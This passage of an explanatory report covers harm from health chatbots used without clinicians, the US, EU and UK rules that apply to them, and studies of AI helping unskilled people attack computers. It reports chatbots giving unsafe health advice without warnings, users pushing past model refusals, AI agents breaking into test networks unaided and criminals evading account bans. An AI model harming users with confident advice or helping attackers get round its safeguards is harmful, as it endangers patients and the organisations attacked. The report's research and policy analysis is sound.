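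We can't tell from these trials whether some medical training is what makes AI useful. The students worked on rare diseases, where unaided people have the most to gain, while the Oxford participants worked on common ones, and the models and tasks differed too. A fair comparison would give laypeople, students and doctors the same model and the same patients, which none of these trials did.

Even if doctors trusted wrong AI answers as often as patients do, their patients would have more protection than people who use AI without a clinician. A doctor can examine the patient and order a blood test, and a pharmacist or colleague may notice a mistake.

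### What happened to two patients

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known case of harm from a chatbot's health advice. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper limit.

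As the patient improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it is toxic in large amounts. He left hospital after three weeks and was still stable two weeks later.

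His doctors never saw the conversation, but they think ChatGPT may have suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other context, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service. The man thought he was running a nutrition experiment, so those terms would hardly have helped him.

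The second patient got a better answer but still took a risk. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had suffered attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since early childhood. Almost three decades of scans and other investigations had not explained them. In June 2025 he began a long conversation with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. At first it listed familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, as one possibility among many. It moved the disease to the top of the list after he added his normal scan results, his high inflammation levels during attacks and, finally, that each attack ended after about four days.

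A genetic test he arranged himself supported the diagnosis, and specialists in Hamburg later confirmed it. By then he had bought colchicine, the usual drug for the disease, from a pharmacy in Egypt and started taking it. His attacks stopped for the first time since childhood, but his liver enzymes rose, and he had to pause the treatment and resume it at half the dose.

DeepSeek had repeatedly advised him to see a specialist before starting treatment, but it had also discussed specific doses and called his symptoms "classic". Pauz and colleagues suspect that general advice to see a doctor has little effect when it comes with a confident diagnosis and instructions for treatment. That seems plausible, though this man also had a good reason to lose patience with doctors.

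Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report in *You're Not Crazy* that a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis developed delusions while using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear how often such cases are new illness and how often a chatbot worsens an existing one.

A case report can establish that something happened and, with blood tests or a saved conversation, provide good evidence of why, but it cannot show how often it happens. Nobody knows how many people asked a chatbot about salt and came to no harm, or how many undiagnosed patients got a wrong answer from DeepSeek and gave up.

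Doctors also publish cases because they are unusual. Bromide poisoning had become so rare that any new case was interesting. A patient who reaches hospital a day late with appendicitis, after a chatbot attributed the pain to something they ate, looks like any other late patient unless someone asks about chatbot use. Case reports will therefore tend to miss ordinary harms like this one, which may well be the most common kind.

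Tests of chatbots leave the same question open. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes a test in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to vague questions about symptoms to be correct, but notes that the test did not count actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment. Emergency departments could start to fill this gap by asking every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming and what it had advised. This would miss people who never came, but it could show whether chatbot users arrived later and sicker than other patients.

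### Does "misuse" fit?

Hardly any of these cases involve misuse. The man who ate bromide wanted to be healthier, and someone who lies down in a dark room with a brain haemorrhage is following the advice they were given. Both mistakenly relied on AI. Refusing to answer health questions to prevent such mistakes would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

The man who treated himself with colchicine is a less clear case because he knowingly ignored the advice to see a specialist first. But he was not trying to harm anyone else, and competent adults may take risks with their own health that a doctor may not take with a patient's.

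Mistaken reliance on AI can also hurt a patient who had no part in the decision and may be unable to object. Parents ask chatbots about their children's fevers, and adult children ask about a confused parent's medicines. Among amateur users of medical AI, people asking for someone else have the strongest claim to extra protection built into the product. A chatbot can identify them by asking who the patient is.

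## Which health rules apply when no clinician is involved?

Medical boards can revoke the licence of a doctor who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, but they have no power over a patient who does so at home. Other health rules might protect the patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. States decide who may practise medicine or offer therapy, and prescription laws limit which drugs people can buy.

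### The maker's purpose

Under federal law, a machine or similar article counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for treating, curing or preventing a disease. The definition depends on purpose rather than technology, so an app that records sleep to encourage better habits is not a device, but the same app is one if its maker sells it to detect sleep apnoea.

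Device makers generally have to register with the FDA, follow quality rules and report serious harm. Riskier products also need the agency's permission before they go on sale. The duty to report harm would be especially useful for chatbots, since harm to people who follow bad advice at home probably goes mostly unrecorded.

In December 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA lists them as software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and supporting clinical decisions.

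The lifestyle exclusion depends heavily on how a maker describes its product. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, an app that tracks sleep and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety", is a wellness product, but an app whose maker says it helps treat an anxiety disorder is not. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, and it warns that belonging to the category does not show that a product is safe or effective. A chatbot that discusses a user's chest pain fits this exclusion badly, so its maker needs another basis for avoiding the device rules.

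### An exemption that depends on a licence

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software supporting clinical decisions must meet to be exempt from the device rules. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional and must not replace that person's judgment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

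The exemption relies on a professional to review the software's reasoning. The FDA counts as professionals only people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. It does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because even a doctor is unlikely to have time for that review. Nor does it exempt software that analyses medical images, which include any picture analysed for a medical purpose. An app that assesses a phone photo of a mole is therefore not exempt, even if only dermatologists use it.

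The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among the functions that can qualify for the exemption when a professional receives them. The same function built for patients cannot qualify, because software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets "the definition of a device". So on paper, US device law is stricter about software for amateurs than about software for doctors, whereas the EU AI Act drops the deployer's duties when someone uses AI privately.

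The FDA has never fully worked out its rules for patients' software. Its 2017 draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, covered software for both patients and professionals, but the final version focused largely on professionals, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). For patients' software, the FDA now refers companies to older policies, under which it chooses not to enforce the device rules against some lower-risk functions. One such policy, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), applies this leniency to questionnaires that use a person's symptoms to suggest possible conditions or the right kind of health facility. Participants in the Oxford trial often got these same decisions wrong.

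The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency previously expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options, but it now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but one that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours is still a regulated device.

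Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the changes were not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The agency made them without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

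The revisions mainly loosened the rules for doctors' software, which makes the doctor's review more important. But the doctors who answered questions about skin conditions with an AI's help sometimes relied on it when it was wrong, so the review that the exemption depends on is a weaker safeguard than assumed.

### A chatbot with no medical purpose

ChatGPT can advise patients, but it isn't a medical device because the device rule applies to software its maker intends for a medical purpose. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, says that companies do not generally intend foundation models, the broad models behind chatbots, for use as devices. A company that adapts such a model into a medical app may well have made a device.

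In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" but helps people understand test results and prepare for appointments. It also reported that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT questions about health and wellness.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of Harvard argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer should not settle the matter. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, its distribution and what the company knows about its customers. Martin and Peile assume that people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid paying for a doctor, and argue that if OpenAI does not prevent this, diagnosis is part of the design.

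The last step is too broad, because it would also cover a medical encyclopaedia, which does not stop readers from diagnosing themselves either. The product's design and marketing are better evidence. ChatGPT Health combines a person's own records with advice, and its launch marketing showed users asking how to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* Both make it a much stronger candidate for regulation than the ordinary chatbot.

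So far the FDA has not taken that view. Makary said companies could operate without FDA regulation if their software "is simply providing information" (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight*). MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview.

This discourages companies from making their chatbots more accurate. A chatbot that interviews people about their symptoms, like those that did better in Google's trial, looks more like a diagnostic tool than one that only answers what it is asked. Adding such an interview therefore weakens a company's claim that its product has no medical purpose. The company can keep its disclaimer by leaving the interview out, but users then get a less accurate chatbot.

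Companies that openly sell medical software face a harder route. UpDoc, whose app helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, got FDA clearance in December 2025. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set. McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc calls its app the first cleared software with a language model that talks to patients.

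The US health department nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The two statements may be compatible, because the FDA's 2024 paper used that term only for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and UpDoc's model does not choose the dose.

RAPS reports that FDA advisers, considering a hypothetical chatbot that would treat major depression without a prescription, worried about patients using it without ever seeing a mental health professional. People already use general chatbots for emotional support with no professional involved. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that this everyday use complicates the idea of intended use.

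An article in the magazine Reason makes a serious case against wider regulation, arguing that treating mental health chatbots as medical devices would impose high costs on simple tools that help people. Those costs would matter most to people who cannot afford a therapist. But the argument is stronger for an app that teaches breathing exercises than for one that tells a suicidal person whether to seek help.

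### The FDA's next proposal

In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, it proposed testing them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

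Monitoring would work better in hospitals than in homes. Hospital staff may notice that a program keeps missing a diagnosis, and they have someone to report it to. A person whose chatbot wrongly dismissed a symptom may never connect their illness to the chatbot's advice.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change any rule and describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. Patients, health providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments on it by the time the comment period closed in October, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Better tests for devices would still not cover a chatbot that the FDA does not treat as a device.

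### Europe and the UK

EU device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, which the Medical Device Regulation defines by the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for doctors' software. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, its Court of Justice held that software checking a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though doctors use it. EU law therefore treats the doctor's and the patient's versions of an interaction checker much more alike than American law does.

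General chatbots can fall outside medical device rules in the UK, as they can in the United States. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency wrote in 2023 that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of the launch of ChatGPT Health, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health with Isolated, Encrypted Health Data Controls*. The reason may have been data protection issues with health records rather than device law. People in those places could still ask the ordinary chatbot about their health.

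### State laws on therapy and titles

US states regulate the practice of health professions, so they can act where the FDA does not. In August 2025, Illinois became the first state to specifically regulate how licensed therapists use AI, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to keep therapy in the hands of qualified people and protect consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems".

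Most of the detailed limits apply to therapists. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) says that Illinois therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. They may use it to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the result. If AI provides supplementary support during therapy, they must tell the client in writing why they are using it and get consent.

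The Act also stops companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not "purport to offer therapy". The state's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

A therapist in Chicago therefore may not have a chatbot conduct a session with a client, but the client can go home and tell ChatGPT about the same problem without breaking any rule. OpenAI has probably not broken one either, provided it does not offer the chatbot as therapy.

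California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, phrases or design features that suggest the system holds a health licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The law lets the state's health licensing boards enforce this ban even against companies that have never held a licence.

MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told FDA advisers that some commercial chatbots claim to be therapists. Stopping such claims should make some users more cautious. But AB 489 does not require the advice to be right, and the man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide did not need to believe ChatGPT was a doctor to do so.

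Utah took a narrower approach in March 2025, requiring suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI. That helps someone who might mistake the chatbot for a person, but most people who open a general chatbot already know it is AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it controls | Effect on someone using a general chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapists, and anyone offering therapy to the public | How AI may take part in therapy | None, unless the company offers the chatbot as therapy |
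| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Suggestions that the AI has a health licence | Protects against false titles but not wrong advice |
| Utah chatbot law | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | None, unless the chatbot is for mental health |

Other states are legislating quickly. Martin and Peile count more than 200 statutes in 48 states, mostly concerned with transparency, consumer protection and child safety. They also cite a December 2025 executive order authorising the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too onerous, so some of these laws may not last. The American Medical Association has asked Congress to make the FDA clarify which health AIs are wellness products and which are devices. A clear answer would apply nationwide and would affect general chatbots, which the Illinois and Utah laws mostly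 do not affect.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe

In October 2026, Utah also began a one-year pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to people who have not seen a doctor. The AI can choose only treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month.

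*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in the pilot. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

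Patients are still amateurs, but they no longer have to recognise a bad recommendation on their own, as they do with a general chatbot, because the company and its reviewing physicians also check for mistakes. The state also knows which company is responsible and can compare the AI's decisions with the physicians'. There is no comparable record for the millions of people who ask a chatbot what to put on their skin.

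Staged review can miss rare mistakes, however. If physicians find no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in a thousand has about a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious damage, but it would be harder to accept for drugs such as blood thinners, where a single wrong dose can be dangerous. The physicians also depend on what the patient told the AI. For example, doctors generally advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy, but a physician who reads the record later cannot know that a patient is pregnant if the AI did not ask.

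Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe but cannot waive federal device law. The FDA's August paper covers functions ranging from giving information to prescribing medication autonomously, so pilots like Utah's could eventually also come under federal rules.

### Checks at the pharmacy

Some controls apply whatever a chatbot recommends. ChatGPT can tell someone to take an antibiotic, but a US pharmacy may not supply one without a valid prescription. The rule works equally well against bad advice from a chatbot, a website or a neighbour, because the pharmacist does not need to know the source.

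Before handing over a medicine, pharmacists also look for dangerous doses, allergies and interactions with other drugs, and they can refuse to dispense or call the prescriber. This gives Nolla's patients a second check that does not depend on the AI. But pharmacists can only check against what they know, and if someone fills prescriptions at two unconnected pharmacies, each may see only part of the list.

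These protections are weaker for products sold without a prescription. Anyone can buy a painkiller from a supermarket shelf and give a child the dose that a chatbot suggested. Limits on quantity help a little. In the UK, for example, shops other than pharmacies may sell paracetamol tablets only in packs of up to 16, which makes a large overdose less convenient whether or not AI is involved.

Dietary supplements get even less scrutiny because the FDA does not approve them before they go on sale. St John's wort, a herbal remedy that people take for low mood, can make contraceptive pills less effective. A pharmacist might notice the problem if the customer mentioned taking both, but an online supplement shop has no reason to ask what else the customer takes.

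Some purchases avoid the controls altogether. The man with bromide poisoning bought a chemical online, so no pharmacist could ask what it was for. The man with familial Mediterranean fever got his colchicine from a pharmacy in Egypt. Unlicensed websites also sell prescription drugs to people without a prescription, and the tablets may be fake or the wrong strength. Customs officers can seize parcels, and regulators can try to shut the sites down, but a buyer who trusts a chatbot's diagnosis may have taken the drug before either happens.

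Delayed care is the hardest gap to close because it does not involve a purchase. Someone who stays in bed with chest pain does not need a prescription or see a pharmacist. Of the rules described here, only device law could require a company to test whether its chatbot tells such a person to call an ambulance, and the FDA does not currently apply that law to general chatbots.

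## How far does AI let unskilled people attack computers?

Attacks on computers are mostly misuse, because someone who breaks into a stranger's computer usually means harm, unlike the patients who followed bad advice at home. For a long time, these attacks required either skill or a tool that a skilled person had written. Specialists mockingly called people who ran such tools without understanding them "script kiddies".

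In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Schneier argues that computers have been separating ability from skill for decades and that AI is doing so faster. This worries him because long training also instils a moral code, which would explain why so few doctors poison people. People who get the ability from a machine miss both the training and the moral code.

### A trial with 157 people

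"Uplift" means how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as web search. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned the non-profit research organisation RAND to measure uplift among non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

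The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which people attack a practice system to reach hidden text. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers linked the tasks into three chains, each amounting to a complete attack, and participants had eight hours.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. But the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

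Because the researchers split 157 people by both skill and access to AI, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 20% of those without it finished. An 18-point difference would then have a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 37 points. Such a result would be weak evidence that AI helps novices, and shouldn't be read as evidence that it doesn't.

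Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they compare only people who finished, when AI may have affected who did.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a small case study of a beginner starting such exercises, also found that AI made the early stages easier by providing an overview and guidance. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack before it much improves their chances of completing one.

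Half of the participants with AI ran into at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals made these participants less efficient, so the same models without safeguards might have helped more.

### The same tasks with an AI agent

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which reports a very different result on the same challenges. The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands itself, see what happens and try again. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for all of them. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

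Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete tasks that technical participants had failed to complete with 2025 chatbots. Installing it may still deter some people, though a chatbot can help with that.

The models had improved, but the agent also took over most of the work that people had been doing badly. A participant using a chatbot had to understand its suggestion, carry it out correctly and describe the result, and could make a mistake at any of these steps, as participants in the Oxford medical trial did. Claude Code ran the commands itself and had direct access to their output, so it didn't need anyone to describe the result. RAND changed both the model and the way people used it, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

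Another difference is that the trial measured how often novices succeed, while the follow-up measured what the software can do when used by RAND's researchers, who knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stuck process. The researchers also saw one model use progress that another had made on the same system, so at least one run was easier than a fresh start. A second randomised trial, giving novices agents instead of chatbots, would show how many of them succeed.

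Results from a security contest suggest that skill still matters. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day event held by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Of 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents, and these completed up to 1.4 times more tasks than the others. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times more, while less skilled teams did worse. If teams chose whether to use AI, part of the difference may reflect which teams chose it.

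The contest's results are compatible with RAND's follow-up. Experts can get more out of an agent than beginners do, but beginners can still use one to break into a badly protected system. That ability matters more than the experts' advantage for the harm amateurs can do, because amateurs can look for easy targets.

Money can also replace some of the skill. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

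### A company network with no planted way in

RAND's practice systems had deliberately planted flaws, and nobody was defending them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and it underwent a security design review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

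GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a network without human help in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Since nobody guided the model, the skill of the person who started it made no difference.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A novice using the public version would therefore meet many refusals, although a persistent one might get some requests through.

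Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. In a real company, defenders might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off access. Small firms often have nobody watching at night, so the test was closer to reality for them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the result seriously. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it wrote that progress in AI changes "the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

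### Accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies' records give some evidence of what attackers actually do with AI, as opposed to what tests show they could do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

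The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail about what the users had done, so the sample probably favours persistent users over people who tried something once and lost their account. It also misses people who used other models.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Detection probably isn't the whole explanation, because they also see more low- and mid-skill users asking for help during live attacks, not only with preparation. But the score measures how worrying an account's use of AI is, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so an increase from 33% to 56% doesn't mean that successful attacks rose by the same proportion.

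An attacker's apparent skill and range of techniques, which security analysts used to judge attackers by, are now weak indicators of risk. The least skilled users in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. An AI model can do technical work that its user does not know how to do, so a long list of techniques no longer shows that the user is experienced.

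Guru and colleagues learned more from the stage of an attack at which people used AI. Most used it to prepare, and 560 of the 832 had it help write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts may make skill look less important than it is. Unskilled people who got nowhere probably left too little evidence to be included, so the unskilled users in the study are those who did something substantial with AI. Skill and risk could be more closely linked among everyone who tries to misuse Claude than in the study.

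Skill also seems to have mattered in the most serious case. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although many medium-risk accounts used about the same number of techniques. Its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. Building that software took expertise in 2025, but anyone can now download free software that does much of the same.

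### Amateurs, career criminals and state groups

Penetration testers are legitimate professionals who break into clients' networks under contracts that define what they may attack. Criminals have no such contract, however skilled they are, so strictly speaking even a career criminal is an amateur user. To find out what AI adds, it helps to separate attackers who make a living from crime or work for a state from those who do neither.

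Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The main cyber cases sort as follows:

| Case | Closest group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | State | They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Career criminals | One took data on thousands of organisations through a single software supplier |
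| A thief who had previously attacked hotel-booking sites | Career criminal | They attacked about thirty AI companies in four days |
| Resellers of supposedly cheap access to Claude | Career criminals | They gave customers a different model and stole their login details |
| A Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Unclear | It targeted about fifty organisations and took student and citizen records |
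| A lone French-speaking political activist | Amateur | They took about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

The undergraduates were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations, so they were not beginners. They also collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Anthropic does not establish that they worked for the Chinese state, so they could belong in any of the three groups.

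The activist is the clearest amateur on the list. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a "low-level" activist into a serious threat, which fits the scale of the campaign. But it is unclear what this person could have done before AI. They used a previously undocumented weakness against at least four websites, which would once have marked them as an expert but no longer does, because Claude helped them.

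Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. The list would not include a teenager who tried and failed to get into a school's network, so it cannot be used to estimate how common amateurs are.

Amateur attacks have also become harder to recognise. As CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains, investigators have long taken sophisticated operations as a sign of state hackers and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack. Investigators who still relied on it would mistake some amateurs for professionals.

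No source discussed here gives the share of AI-assisted attacks that amateurs carry out. RAND's researchers recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database could help estimate that share if it also recorded what investigators later learned about the attackers' occupations and experience.

### Arrests of novices and teenagers

AI companies often cannot learn who an attacker is, but police sometimes do. Several of the best-known arrests involving AI took place in Japan. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man who had no background in information technology and had used generative AI to write a malicious program. Police knew of no damage from it, and a court later gave him a suspended sentence.

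In early 2025, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, to obtain phone contracts. They had reportedly used ChatGPT to improve their software. In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of data on about seven million customers of an internet café chain. He had also reportedly used ChatGPT, but he had been teaching himself to program since primary school.

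All five were amateurs, but only the 25-year-old clearly fits the description of an unskilled person, and he is not known to have harmed anyone. The 17-year-old might have managed much of his attack without AI. Teenagers could carry out such attacks before chatbots were common. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2026 that a young British hacker had pleaded guilty to leaking footage of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. The footage appeared online in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

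Arrests probably make amateurs look more important than they are, because beginners leave more traces than experienced criminals and police can more easily arrest a schoolboy in their own country than a spy in another. Anthropic's selection of notable cases has the opposite bias, since few beginners do anything remarkable enough to be included. Amateurs' true share lies somewhere between what the two sources suggest, but that doesn't narrow it down much.

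### Cheap models and familiar weaknesses

The NCSC hears from organisations under attack, whichever AI model the attacker used. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, warned of attacks using software that lets AI agents run much of an intrusion. Developers originally wrote this software for authorised security tests. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

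The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper largely because this software is widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software use a model, and the customer's key works like a password. The illegal resellers sell access without the AI company's approval, often using keys stolen from its customers. Someone who cannot get past a company's safeguards can use an open model, and someone whose account the company has closed can buy access from a reseller.

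Agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. But they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Such practice has to come before the attack, and the agency expects less room for error than before. A forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's warning, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

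The NCSC does not say how many of these attackers were amateurs. Martin reports that the FBI had linked the most prominent attack software to both criminals and state-sponsored groups. Novices can use the same cheap, ready-made tools, but experienced attackers have at least as much reason to use them.

### Patching

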